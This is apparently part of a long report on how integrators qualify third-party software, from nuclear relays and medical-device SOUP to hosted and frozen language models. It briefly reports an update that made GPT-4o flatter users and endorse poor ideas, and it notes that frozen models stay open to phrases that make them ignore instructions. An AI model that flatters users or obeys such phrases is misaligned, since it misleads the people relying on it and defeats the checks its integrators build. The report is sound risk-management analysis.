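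Charles Brown, who led the committee's review, used EPRI's reactor example to make a different objection. The utility in that example had considered adding a separate hardware watchdog to each controller but decided that the built-in diagnostics, monthly tests and manual switches were enough. Brown thought this sent a "terrible message", because a silent software failure might disable several channels at once. He pointed out that IEC 61508 itself warns that such failures can cause large errors in reliability calculations for redundant systems.

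If two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and only 1% of each channel's failures come from a fault that disables both, the two fail together about once in 90,000 demands, 11 times as often as if they were independent. The integrator cannot determine the rate of joint failures from a certificate for a single controller.

Benner agreed that certification does not replace the design requirements for the whole system. The integrator still has to decide whether the system needs a watchdog, and a certificate is no reason to leave one out.

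### Production excellence and independent checks

British nuclear operators face similar difficulties when they buy smart devices, which are instruments and controls with built-in software that users can configure but not rewrite. Operators must provide both legs of the British justification, so a strong second leg does not replace the first.

The first leg is production excellence. The operator assesses how the manufacturer specified, designed and tested the device, and compares this with the standards for the device's safety class. Operators commonly send the manufacturer a long questionnaire based on IEC 61508 and then check the answers against the manufacturer's records.

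If the assessment finds a gap, the operator carries out a compensating activity to address it. For example, if the manufacturer cannot show that it tested each part of its code separately, the operator could pay for those tests now. A long operating history would be a poorer substitute, because it might not include the functions that the tests would have exercised. The interviews about old code in EPRI's example worked much like a compensating activity, since they addressed a particular weakness in the supplier's records.

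The second leg is independent confidence-building measures. Specialists from outside the manufacturer examine the finished device, for instance by analysing its code, running statistical tests or studying its failures in service. The operator needs these checks even if the manufacturer's process has no gaps, because a good process can still produce a faulty device. The checks become more demanding as the safety class rises.

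The same technique can belong to either leg. An operator might use code analysis either to compensate for missing design reviews or to provide an independent check of the finished device. If it counts the same analysis towards both legs, it overstates its evidence.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published guidance in 2020 on selecting, assessing and qualifying commercial digital equipment for nuclear plants. This guidance is technical advice, separate from the agency's safety standards. When the NRC prepared Regulatory Guide 1.250, its staff found no IAEA safety requirements or safety guides on the subject. An operator that buys the same device for plants in several countries may therefore have to justify it separately in each country.

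### When the supplier cannot show compliance

Some manufacturers will never pass an assessment of production excellence, because they followed no recognised standard or will not answer the questionnaire. Adelard's Cogs approach is for commercial components from such manufacturers. The assessor starts with claims about how the component must behave in its intended use, then breaks each claim into smaller ones until the assessor can obtain evidence to support them.

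As an invented example, suppose a plant wants to use a temperature transmitter whose manufacturer has closed. The transmitter must be accurate to within 1°C, respond within two seconds and signal when its sensor breaks. Engineers can test accuracy and response time on a bench across the full range of temperatures. To test the fault signal, they can disconnect the sensor, short-circuit it and lower the supply voltage, and then watch what the transmitter does. They can also look for weaknesses common in this kind of device, such as a stored setting that changes after a loss of power.

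The approach directs effort to the properties that matter for safety, whereas reviewers checking compliance might spend days on a missing document that doesn't affect those properties. It also makes gaps in the evidence visible. If the engineers can find no evidence about what happens when the transmitter's memory fails, everyone who reads the case can see that the claim about signalling faults is unsupported.

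If the supplier withholds evidence, Cogs cannot produce it. Without access to the code, the plant would have to rely heavily on tests and experience, which can support only modest claims about reliability. The assessor may conclude that the transmitter is good enough for a display that operators can compare with other instruments, but not for a system that shuts down the reactor.

### What the buyer of a learned model receives

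An integrator that buys a learned model usually receives much less information than the team that visited the controller's manufacturer. The main document is often a system card, in which the developer describes the model's abilities, the tests it ran and the risks it found.

| What the controller's survey team could do | What the buyer of a general-purpose model usually gets |
|---|---|
| Examine development and testing on site | The developer's published account of its tests |
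| Choose a requirement and follow it through the design, code and tests | No opportunity to choose what to examine |
| Question the engineers who wrote the software | Help from support or sales staff |
| Read all the outstanding problem reports | The limitations that the developer has decided to publish |
| Agree terms for confidential information | Standard terms, unless the customer is important |

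A system card can be long and candid but still omit information the integrator needs. For example, a hospital that wants a model to write discharge letters needs to know how often the model changes a dose. The card may instead cover whether the model could help someone make a weapon, which matters to the public but doesn't help the hospital decide whether to rely on the letters.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. Providers of some open-source models are exempt. The documentation includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. These details should help an integrator specify what the model needs from the surrounding system, as IEC 62304 requires for SOUP. But the Act does not give the integrator a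 right to visit the developer, question its engineers or check the documents against its records.

Public disclosure also varies widely between developers and can get worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 to 95, so an integrator may learn far more by choosing a different developer. A high score doesn't show that a developer's model is reliable, because the index measures only disclosure.

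Outside auditors may soon see more than customers can. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of AI developers from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Embedded evaluators could be especially useful because, like the inspectors in nuclear source verification, they would be present during the work. They might notice that a developer had skipped a test or ignored a warning, which someone visiting a year later could miss. But Amodei proposed them as part of a plan to control the pace of AI development, and evaluators with that purpose may never check whether a model copies doses correctly. An integrator would benefit only if the evaluators' work covered properties that its product depends on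 and it could read the results.

Even a full survey would establish less about a learned model than about the reactor controller. A team could check how the developer chose its data, protected its test sets, controlled versions and handled reports of failures, and poor answers would be a good reason to reject the model. But the team could not trace a requirement to particular weights. Interviews filled this gap for the controller's old code because its engineers could explain why they had written a particular routine. Interviews with the model's developer would not fill it, because nobody wrote the weights.

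### Can a small buyer bargain?

A small integrator has little influence over a large model developer. Its fees may be a tiny part of the developer's income, and an audit visit would take up senior engineers' time and expose trade secrets. The utility EPRI describes was willing to pay for the extra work and protect the supplier's secrets, but the first supplier was still not interested.

Sharing an audit would make it more affordable for buyers and more worthwhile for the supplier. Suppose an audit costs $90,000, and a utility wants ten controllers at $3,000 each. The audit would cost three times as much as the controllers. If 30 utilities with similar needs shared it, each would pay $3,000, and the supplier would host one visit for orders totaling 300 controllers.

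US nuclear utilities already share audits of their suppliers through a consortium called NUPIC. It sends each audit report to its members, and each member remains responsible for deciding whether the audit meets its own requirements. Greg Galletti of the NRC described this arrangement at the committee's July meeting. Sharing saves the utilities most of the cost of an audit.

Hospitals or medical-device companies could do something similar with model developers by agreeing on questions that apply to nearly all of them, such as whether the developer records failures that customers report and whether its test data was kept out of training. One trusted team could examine the evidence and give a confidential report to every member. Each member would still have to test the model for its own use, because an audit cannot show that a model suited to summarising notes is also suited to advising patients.

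It is harder to agree on what counts as passing. The certificate route works for controllers because IEC 61508 gives certifying bodies detailed technical requirements to check. Independent bodies also certify AI developers against an international management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how a company manages its AI work and does not set a level of reliability for a particular model. Buyers who accepted such a certificate in place of a survey would repeat the weakness that Rahn found in ANAB's early audits.

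Developers would also need a reason to take part. Manufacturers of controllers sought certification because large industries wanted certified equipment, and nuclear plants benefited from demand they could not have created themselves. Banks, hospitals and governments may together be important enough customers to have the same effect on model developers. A regulator could also help by accepting confidential evidence directly from the developer, as the FDA does with master files.

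Without a shared audit, a small integrator can still choose among suppliers. It could use a model with published weights, which it can run on its own computers and test as long as it likes, although the developer may not have published the training records. It could also restrict the model to a task whose results a conventional program can check. EPRI's utility could reject the first controller because another manufacturer sold one that could do the same job. A company that designs its product around one developer's model may not have that choice later, so before the design begins it should find out what the developer will disclose.

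## What happens when the component changes after acceptance?

An integrator accepts one version of a component for one use, because the evidence covers only that version and that use. The test results come from running that version, and the failure analysis covers the plant or device around it. After a new release, the integrator cannot assume that either still applies. The reliability bound for widely used software drops after an upgrade for the same reason.

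An acceptance can also become invalid even if the component does not change. Operators may start using it differently, or someone may discover a fault that was always there. The integrator therefore needs a way to learn about and assess changes and faults for as long as the product is in service.

### Keeping a nuclear dedication valid

EPRI makes the utility responsible for a dedication until the device leaves the plant. The utility records which software version each device contains. Its purchase orders for spares name the dedicated version and require the supplier to give notice of any change, so that the utility can assess a new version before it arrives.

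The utility then asks for a written description of the changes and the revised development documents. It checks the changes against the criteria it used in the original dedication and may repeat tests to confirm that nothing else broke. EPRI advises particular care with properties that the plant needs but the supplier's published specifications do not cover, because the supplier may control them less closely. Repairs also need attention because a technician may routinely install the latest software, as happened with the controller that EPRI's utility rejected.

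The utility may keep the old version if it is adequate. This saves the cost of reviewing every release, but the supplier will gradually forget the old version and may stop supporting it. EPRI therefore asks the utility to reconsider this decision at each later release, based on the combined effect of all the changes it has skipped.

Operators can take a device outside its dedication without changing its software or moving it to another system. For example, if a utility verified a controller only in automatic mode, the dedication does not cover running it manually. The dedication file should therefore state which configurations and conditions the utility verified. EPRI also wants engineers to consider assumptions that the original team never wrote down, which is much harder.

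A commercial supplier doesn't know what each customer uses its product for, so it cannot judge whether a defect threatens a reactor. The utility can, and Part 21 requires it to report such defects, but first it has to hear about them. EPRI recommends negotiating a standing notification agreement before buying the product, and making sure notices reach the right people inside the utility. It also suggests arranging access to design information through escrow, in case the supplier stops supporting the product.

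### A relay that became a digital device

These measures work poorly if the supplier does not announce a change. In 2015, Duke Energy discovered such a change at its Brunswick nuclear plant in North Carolina.

The Allen-Bradley 700-RTC is a timing relay, a switch that operates after a set delay. Its timer originally used a conventional integrated circuit. When that chip became obsolete, it was replaced with a complex programmable logic device (CPLD), a chip whose function depends on how it is programmed. Nuclear Logistics Inc.'s *Report of potential 10CFR Part 21, Allen Bradley Timing Relay Model 700RTC* (2016) explains that Allen-Bradley kept the same part number, published no notice of the change, and still described the relay as "solid state" in its data sheets. The relay also looked the same, because its casing hid the new chip.

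Nuclear Logistics, a firm that dedicates commercial products, dates the change to 2009 or 2010, but Duke reported buying modified relays starting in October 2008.

Brunswick used the relays in the circuits that connect its emergency diesel generators when the plant loses grid power. After a generator's output breaker opens, the timing relay waits 0.7 seconds and then energises a second relay, which closes the breaker. When the second relay switches off, the magnetic field in its coil collapses and produces a spike of about 3,200 to 3,500 volts. The old timing relays worked normally despite this spike, but it kept resetting the timer in the new ones, so their contacts opened and closed repeatedly (chattered).

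Cain (2016), in *ACRS Briefing*, gives an NRC inspector's account of how the plant found the problem.

| March 2015 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | The breaker for generator 3 fails during a simulated loss of grid power |
| 18 | With two new relays fitted, generator 3 passes the test |
| 19–21 | Engineers replace a relay on generator 4 as a precaution, and its breaker attempts to close four times before it succeeds |
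| 21 | All nine relays in stock chatter on the test bench |
| 22 | Engineers put generator 4's original relay back, and the chatter stops |
| 23 | Engineers retest generator 3, and it fails |

The pass on 18 March was misleading because engineers had connected a recorder across the second relay. The recorder suppressed the voltage spike, making the test conditions easier than those in service. Duke then fitted a diode to suppress the spike permanently.

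Duke had dedicated the relays itself, according to its notice in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 29, 2015* (2015). It had not tested the new chip because it did not know that the relay contained one. The NRC's *Operations Center Event Report* (2016) records the same omission in Nuclear Logistics' dedications for other plants. That firm had checked the relay's switching voltages, insulation, range of delays and dimensions, but these checks would not reveal that electrical noise could reset the timer.

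The NRC's *Developing a Technical Basis for Embedded Digital Devices and Emerging Technologies*, a report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, finds that Duke had another chance to notice the change. The plant's procedure for inspecting samples of incoming parts for unexpected digital devices covered relays and should have identified this one. However, Duke's purchasing procedure did not include a check of high-risk items for such changes.

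The problem extended well beyond Brunswick, as five organisations had dedicated nearly 700 of the relays for 12 plant operators. In later tests, Nuclear Logistics found that some contacts still chattered when it injected electrical noise between 2.6 and 20.3 megahertz into the power lines. Passing the power wires through a magnetic ring called a ferrite core solved this. The new design could therefore be acceptable, once a dedicator knew about the chip and tested for its weaknesses.

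The NRC found two violations at Brunswick, one for design control and one for failing to identify problems promptly, and rated both green, the lowest level of significance. It also warned the industry in Information Notice 2016-01, dated 17 February 2016 (NRC, *Information Notices*, 2016).

Recording version numbers would not have helped, because the part number never changed. The Oak Ridge report suggests other ways to find undeclared digital content, including studying the supplier's literature, inspecting the label, asking the manufacturer or requiring disclosure in the purchase order. Here, neither the literature nor the outside of the relay indicated that it contained a chip. Opening a sample would have revealed the chip but might have damaged the relay, so a plant could not open every unit it intended to install.

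Disclosure worked better at Three Mile Island. In September 2008, the operator told the NRC that its replacement reactor trip breakers were not a digital upgrade. The supplier, Nuclear Logistics, then told the operator that the breakers contained microcontrollers, and the operator corrected its application in May 2009.

### Maintaining SOUP in a medical device

IEC 62304 gives maintenance the same importance as development because, according to its introduction, many incidents involve service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates and upgrades.

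OpenRegulatory's *62304 mapping*, a template for device makers, lists the duties that follow the plan for SOUP patches and obsolescence. The maker monitors feedback, evaluates how reported problems affect safety, analyses and approves proposed changes, and informs users and regulators. It then makes the change through its established process and re-releases the modified software. These duties apply to all three safety classes. But OpenRegulatory's *SOP Change Management* shows that clauses 7.4.2 and 7.4.3, which deal with how a change affects existing risk controls, apply only to classes B and C.

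Suppose the supplier of the infusion pump's database releases version 4.3, which repairs the faulty index and adds a faster search. The pump's designers would compare the new anomaly list with the old one and look for new ways the database could return a wrong dose limit. They would repeat the integration tests, check that the drug-code comparison still worked, and record the new version number. If the supplier instead announced it was dropping the database, the designers would have to find a replacement or plan to support the old version themselves.

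A designer can also reject the upgrade, because the standard requires makers to evaluate patches but not to install every one. The designer must still consider any newly published fault in the version inside the pump.

### URGENT/11 and the forgotten network software

The relay caused trouble because it had changed, but in 2019, software that had not changed for years made many medical devices less safe to use.

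In July 2019, the security company Armis announced 11 vulnerabilities, which it named URGENT/11, in IPnet, a network stack (software that lets a device exchange data with other computers). Six of them could let an attacker run programs on the device. The Swedish company Interpeak had written IPnet and licensed it to several makers of operating systems. Wind River bought Interpeak in 2006 and used IPnet in its own operating system, VxWorks.

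The first warnings concerned VxWorks, for which Wind River had prepared patches. Armis later found the same weaknesses in an infusion pump that ran a different operating system, and traced the connection to Interpeak's old licences. On 1 October 2019, the FDA issued a safety communication naming six operating systems, some versions of which might contain the vulnerable code. Some manufacturers could not wait for a patch from IPnet's original supplier because, the FDA explained, their licences let them keep using the software without that supplier's support.

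The FDA said an attacker might take control of a device, stop it working or get information from it. Manufacturers had already identified an imaging system, an infusion pump and an anaesthesia machine as affected. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm to patients, but software for exploiting the weaknesses was publicly available. The FDA asked manufacturers to assess the risk to each device, work with operating-system suppliers on patches, and tell hospitals which devices were affected. In the meantime, hospitals could use firewalls and watch their network traffic.

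A manufacturer with a well-kept SOUP file could still have missed the problem, because the file might name the operating system and its version without mentioning that the operating system contained IPnet. Since 2023, US law has required companies applying to sell most network-connected medical devices to give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device. Older devices may still have no such list.

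Security faults also weaken the case for leaving old software alone. EPRI's utility could reasonably keep a version with a known fault if the plant never produced the input that triggered it. With a security fault, an attacker can produce that input deliberately, so its rarity in normal use offers little protection. The manufacturer has to choose between a version with a known weakness and a patched version it has not yet tested.

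### Downloaded weights and hosted models

An integrator can run downloaded weights on its own computers or send each request to a service that the supplier runs. The choice determines who controls later changes.

| What could change | Downloaded weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The integrator decides whether to replace the file | The supplier can put new weights behind the same name |
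| System instructions, which guide every answer | The integrator writes them | The supplier may add or alter its own |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The integrator chooses them | The supplier may adjust them |
| The software and processors that run the model | The integrator controls them | The supplier controls them |
| Availability | The integrator can keep the model running | The supplier can retire it |

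A supplier can test a change and still miss an effect that matters to its customers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI started to reverse the update three days later. It said that its standard evaluations and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

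The following month, xAI reported that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions for its Grok chatbot on the social network X. The chatbot then raised a particular political topic in replies to unrelated questions. A customer who checked only the model's version would not have detected such a change.

Even an exact copy of a model's weights can behave differently on another computer system. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had degraded its Claude models' answers over the previous weeks, although it had not intended to change the models. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally made a model produce characters from the wrong language.

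An integrator can watch for such changes by repeating its acceptance tests. Suppose the model that writes discharge letters gets a dose wrong in one letter in 1,000, and an unannounced change raises this to one in 100. Every day, the hospital tests the model on 1,000 sets of notes drawn at random and investigates if five or more letters contain a wrong dose. The hospital has about a 97% chance of noticing the change in the first test after it happens. If the model stays the same, the hospital will have a false alarm about once every nine months.

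This monitoring is useful, but some patients may receive faulty letters before the test finishes. It also detects only the errors the hospital chose to count. The Brunswick plant would have had the same problem if it had kept testing voltages and dimensions.

### Pinning a version, and losing it

Suppliers offer a partial remedy called version pinning, in which a customer requests a dated version of the model instead of a general name. OpenAI recommended pinning for products in use in its 2025 developer documentation, because the general name can start referring to a newer version.

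A dated model name does not always keep referring to the same model. In May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected requests for the March preview to it, so customers who had specified the March date received the May model. Google had labelled both as previews, so an integrator should read the terms for previews before relying on the name.

Pinning also lasts only until the supplier retires the version. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The company gave about 11 weeks' notice for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which it retired in October 2025, and about six months' for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Microsoft let customers of its Azure service choose whether their OpenAI models upgraded automatically. A customer who refused every upgrade kept the old version until its retirement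 date, after which requests failed.

These periods are short enough that the maker of a safety-related product could easily run out of time if it starts work only when the notice arrives. In 60 days, a medical-device maker would have to select a successor, repeat the tests and revise the risk analysis. It might also need a new clearance, and the FDA aims to decide on a 510(k), the most common type of application, within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

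Suppliers revise their terms, so an important customer should try to put the version, the notice period and the supplier's duty to announce changes into a contract. It could also ask the supplier to place the model's weights in escrow, as EPRI advises for design information. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but this does not give customers a right to use a retired model.

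### Is it better to freeze the weights?

Downloaded weights avoid most of these problems. The integrator can use a checksum to confirm that every device has the same file. It can also freeze the software that runs the model and keep spare processors in case the manufacturer discontinues them. The acceptance evidence then applies to the exact system in service.

One drawback of freezing the model is lost capability. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by about four months. That gap is small at purchase, but after three years without an update, the frozen model would be more than three years behind. This may matter little for copying medicines into a letter, if the model passed its tests and the task has not changed. It would matter more for a product that interprets difficult scans, where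 a newer model might detect disease that the old one misses.

An integrator who freezes a model also forgoes fixes to it. If researchers find a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions, the phrase will keep working until the integrator changes the model or adds a defence around it. Attackers can download the same weights and search for such phrases without anyone noticing. The ordinary software that runs the model will also need security patches, as network stacks did after the URGENT/11 vulnerabilities were found.

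The conditions of use will change even if the model does not. Doctors will prescribe new medicines, and the hospital may adopt a different format for its notes, so the original test results may no longer apply.

For a narrow task with a dependable check, frozen weights are usually the better choice, provided the integrator schedules regular reviews and can replace the model. A hosted model is easier to justify if its supplier guarantees access to a fixed version for long enough for the integrator to test the next one.

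### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a medical-device maker normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without a new application for each.

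The FDA's guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends a plan with three parts. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker of the retinal classifier could use such a plan to add a third camera. The maker would state the camera model in advance, collect photographs from it and retrain the classifier. The new version could be released under the plan only if, with each of the three cameras, it detected at least 90% of patients who need a specialist. The maker could not use the plan to add detection of a different disease, because the device must stay within its intended use.

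In this example, the maker decides when to change the classifier and tests the new version before any patient depends on it. The maker can do neither when the supplier of a hosted model changes it without notice. A plan cannot make such a change acceptable, because the maker cannot describe the change in advance and would start the protocol only after the new model was in use.

A plan might cover a move from one pinned version to the next if the old version stays available until the new one passes every test. Even then, the maker may struggle to describe the change specifically enough. It can specify a new camera, but a supplier's next general-purpose model may differ in training data, architecture and filters, and the maker may know little about these differences. The FDA might reasonably want to review the new model before allowing it into a device whose errors could cause serious harm.

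The maker also has to plan for a failed test. If the new version does not meet the criteria and the supplier retires the old one on schedule, the device has no authorised model under the plan. The maker then needs a fallback, such as sending every photograph to a specialist.

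## How are regulators and manufacturers treating third-party models now?

Some medical-device makers already build other companies' models into their products, but most of the rules that would cover those models are still under discussion. The makers usually start with a pre-trained model, which its developer has trained on a large body of data and others can use as it is or train further for a particular task. IEC 62304 doesn't mention such models, but most of them fit its definition of SOUP, which includes generally available software that wasn't written for the medical device.

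### Extending SOUP to models

*Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating third-party models as software of unknown pedigree (SOUP). A device maker can add a model to a product as a library inside the program, a service the program calls, or data the program loads when it runs. In all three cases, the maker would list the model as a separate software item and do the usual integration and risk work for SOUP.

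They also want the supplier to explain the model's input data, the algorithm's design and the decisions its output supports. Each topic corresponds to a risk: the training data may not resemble the data in use, the developers may have made technical mistakes, and users may misread the output. Once the device is on sale, the maker should monitor it for emerging biases.

If the supplier provides validation data, the maker should run the model on it during integration testing. Suppose an image model scored 94% in the supplier's laboratory but only 71% inside the device. The maker might find that its software was shrinking the images too much. A matching score would show that the maker had installed the model correctly, but not that the model suited the device's intended patients.

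The proposal has no legal force, and Stirbu and colleagues do not report trying it on a real device. In a later paper, *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development*, St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues accept that pre-trained models are SOUP but call them "a special kind of SOUP" that needs additional guidance. They found no sign that IEC or the European standards bodies had begun work on pre-trained models for healthcare, although both were drafting standards for AI in medical devices. They were well placed to know, since two of them sit on the relevant committees.

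China's medical products regulator has already issued a standard, YY/T 1833.5-2024, on the quality and evaluation of pre-trained models for medical devices. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as the "T" in its number indicates.

In October 2025, St John Lynch and colleagues gave a short quiz to 44 people at a conference on medical-device cybersecurity in Boston. About 30% said they used pre-trained models in product development, 61% said they did not, and 9% were unsure. When asked how to classify such a model, 43% chose "AI component" and 34% chose SOUP. The researchers saw this as evidence of confusion, but a model can be both, so some of the 43% may have understood the rules. The 9% who were unsure whether they used a model had a more basic problem, because a manufacturer cannot control a component it has not identified.

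### Questions for the supplier

St John Lynch and colleagues offer a checklist for makers and regulators, which they compared with the Chinese standard. Many of its questions ask how much the supplier has documented. They include:

- What task did the developer train the model to do, and how similar is the new task?
- Where did the training data come from, and how good was it?
- How well did the model perform before any further training?
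- How much further training does the new task need?
- Does the same input produce an answer with the same meaning every time?
- How does the model cope with noisy or unfamiliar inputs?

One of their examples shows why the similarity of the two tasks matters, and that even a model from the right field may need a lot of work. Swedish researchers downloaded a language model already trained on clinical text and used it to find harmful drug reactions in patient records. They had to annotate more records and train the model further before it reached an F1 score of about 0.8. The F1 score combines the share of real cases that a model finds with the share of its reported cases that are real, and a perfect score is 1.

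If a supplier does not answer these questions, St John Lynch and colleagues expect the maker to test for the worst case. The maker remains legally responsible, and the Consumer Technology Association, a US trade body, wants to keep it that way. The association has asked the FDA to clarify what developers of general models must do, and has argued that the agency's quality-system rules should not apply to those developers. If the FDA agreed, makers would depend on contracts and goodwill for most of their information.

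### When the intended use is hard to pin down

Under IEC 62304 and ISO 14971, a maker's risk analysis starts from the device's intended use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires makers to state an intended use and then identify, reduce and monitor the risks that follow from it. In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, a paper on the regulation, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that this order works badly for language models, even those that a company has adapted to medicine.

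They imagine a tool that helps family doctors decide whether to refer patients with suspected lung cancer. A doctor uploads a chest X-ray and the patient's notes, then asks a question. The maker intends the tool for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer, but one doctor asks it to rule out a lung abscess. A conventional program would have no function for answering that question. The model answers it, so the doctor is using the tool for a disease that the maker never analysed.

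Attempts to reduce the risks can also be hard to assess. Suppose the model invents a symptom that the notes do not mention. The maker can have experts mark such answers as wrong and train the model on their feedback, but the experts may miss an invented symptom that is medically plausible. The maker must also decide how serious such inventions are. The tool looks too dangerous to sell if the maker assumes the worst possible harm each time, but treating inventions as a normal limitation of the technology may underestimate the risk.

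Onitiu and colleagues recommend that the maker explore what the model can do, test specific tasks and ways of prompting it, and only then use the results to define the intended use. The maker would still carry out every stage of risk management afterwards.

Their argument is strongest for products that let users type anything. A manufacturer can prevent much of this drift by writing the prompt itself and accepting only one kind of document. They also worry that a model may learn new uses after release. A model with frozen weights does not learn permanently from its users, though users may still find new uses for it.

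Like St John Lynch and colleagues, they conclude that manufacturers need better documentation from suppliers. They also note that many open-source language models would count as software of unknown pedigree (SOUP).

### A SOUP record for a referral-letter tool

Even a narrow product is difficult to document under the existing SOUP clauses. Suppose a company builds a tool that summarises letters from family doctors to a hospital. A consultant reads each summary and decides how soon to see the patient. If a summary omits that the patient has been coughing blood, someone with cancer could wait months. The consultant can open the original letter, but the company cannot assume a busy consultant always will, so the company puts the software in class C.

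The maker uses a pre-trained model with downloadable weights and does not train it further. The product and all the details below are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identification (8.1.2) | ExampleLM 9B, Example AI Ltd, release 2.1, with a checksum for the weights | Filled |
| Planning (5.1.1, 5.1.5, 5.1.7) | The weights, prompt and supporting software are under version control. The plans cover integration tests and the risks from wrong summaries. | Filled |
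| Function (5.3.3) | Includes every medicine, allergy and warning sign in the letter, and adds nothing | Filled weakly |
| Performance (5.3.3) | Summarises a letter of up to 3,000 words within 20 seconds | Filled |
| Needs (5.3.4) | A graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and version 1.8 of the software that runs the model | Filled |
| Segregation (5.3.5) | The model has no network connection and cannot change the letter, the patient's record or the appointment | Filled |
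| Architecture review (5.3.6) | Reviewers confirm that the server has enough memory and processing power at the busiest times | Filled |
| Contribution to hazards (7.1.2) | Omitted symptom, invented symptom, wrong dose, or reversed meaning, such as "chest pain" for "no chest pain" | Filled weakly |
| Known anomalies (7.1.3) | The developer says only that the model can make mistakes | Not filled |
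| Maintenance (6.1) | The maker keeps release 2.1 and reviews new releases twice a year | Filled weakly |
| Changes (7.4.1) | The maker repeats every test, because the release notes do not explain which summaries would change | Filled weakly |

The maker can fill in six entries properly because they cover properties that a model shares with other software. A model is a file that needs a certain processor, takes a measurable time to run and can be isolated from other systems. The entries about what the model writes are the difficult ones.

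#### The functional requirements

As with the discharge letters, a conventional program can check the medicines. Warning signs are harder to check. The hospital could list 30 of them, including unexplained weight loss, but a doctor may write that a patient's trousers keep falling down. A program that searches for "weight loss" would not detect that the summary had omitted this sign.

Clinicians can read the letters and mark the warning signs themselves. To show with 95% confidence that the model omits a warning sign from fewer than one in 100 letters that contain one, the maker needs to test it on 299 such letters and find no omissions. If one letter in 20 contains a warning sign, the clinicians must read about 6,000 letters to find that many.

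A letter can also mention something important that is on no list, such as a brother's death from the same disease at 40. The maker could require the model to include everything clinically important, but two consultants may disagree about what counts. If the model included everything either wanted, the summary might be nearly as long as the letter.

The maker can strengthen this entry by having the model select sentences from the letter instead of writing its own. The tool could then display those sentences word for word, and a simple program could confirm that each one came from the letter, so the model could no longer invent a symptom. It could still omit a symptom, or quote a sentence that is misleading without the sentence that follows it.

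#### The hazards and the anomaly list

The maker can list the main kinds of wrong summary but cannot easily rank them, because an omitted symptom might be a mild rash or the only sign of cancer. Onitiu and colleagues describe this difficulty, which a narrow task reduces but does not remove. The maker can at least assume the worst for every item on the hospital's list of warning signs.

The anomaly list is the weakest part of the record. When the infusion pump's database supplier reported a faulty index, it named the effect and the trigger, which was a power failure during an update. A model's developer usually cannot write such an entry because it does not know which letters will make the model leave out a symptom, and this depends partly on a prompt that the device maker wrote. A general warning about false statements is too vague for the device maker to analyse.

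An auditor could still accept the file, because clause 7.1.3 covers only published lists.

The maker can compile its own list of known anomalies instead. Suppose that during early tests the model omits a warning sign from 12 letters, and nine contain a table of test results. The maker can add this pattern to the list and have the tool show the consultant the whole letter whenever it detects a table. This would be a useful control, but the list would contain only the patterns found in testing, and the maker would have to check it again for each new release.

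St John Lynch and colleagues' checklist would add information that the SOUP record does not require. The maker might learn, for example, that most of the model's medical training text was American. British doctors write "adrenaline" where American doctors write "epinephrine", so the maker would know to test for confusion between drug names.

### What the FDA asked about a device built on Llama 2

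At least one company, the consultancy Innolitics, has put a similar case to the FDA. *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* (2024), published by Innolitics, reproduces the agency's written comments on a proposed device called Contrast Llama. The device was meant to determine which part of the body a CT scan showed and whether the patient had received a contrast agent, a substance that makes blood vessels and organs easier to see.

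The device contained two models that Innolitics had not trained, and the company described both as off-the-shelf software. An image model measured the organs in the scan. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, read the text labels attached to the scan and served as a backup when the image was unavailable. Innolitics ran Llama 2 locally, with its weights frozen and its randomness set to zero, and repeated the tests to check that the answers stayed the same.

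The FDA asked for much more. It wanted an engineering description of the models and how their developers had trained them, including the number of layers, the training methods and the mix of patients in the data. It acknowledged that some items might apply only to the image model. But Meta had released Llama 2's weights without a detailed account of its training data, so Innolitics could not have answered every relevant question about the language model.

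The agency also rejected the test plan. Innolitics had proposed testing on 200 scans from four US institutions, with a target of over 90% accuracy. The FDA said that 200 scans were too few for a device meant to work with any manufacturer's scanner, and that it could not judge the target without knowing how people would use the result. Only about 50 of the scans would have shown the head, so even if a model recognised all of them, its true miss rate for heads could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

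The FDA also asked what the device would do if the two models disagreed. At a later meeting, it said it preferred a frozen model because a changing "black box" would be much harder to test. It added that it had no clear criteria yet for language models.

These were early comments on one product, not a decision to approve or reject it. But the company still had to explain how the developer had trained the model, even though it had called the model off-the-shelf. In this respect, the comments are stricter than the SOUP clauses and closer to the FDA's Enhanced documentation level.

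### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

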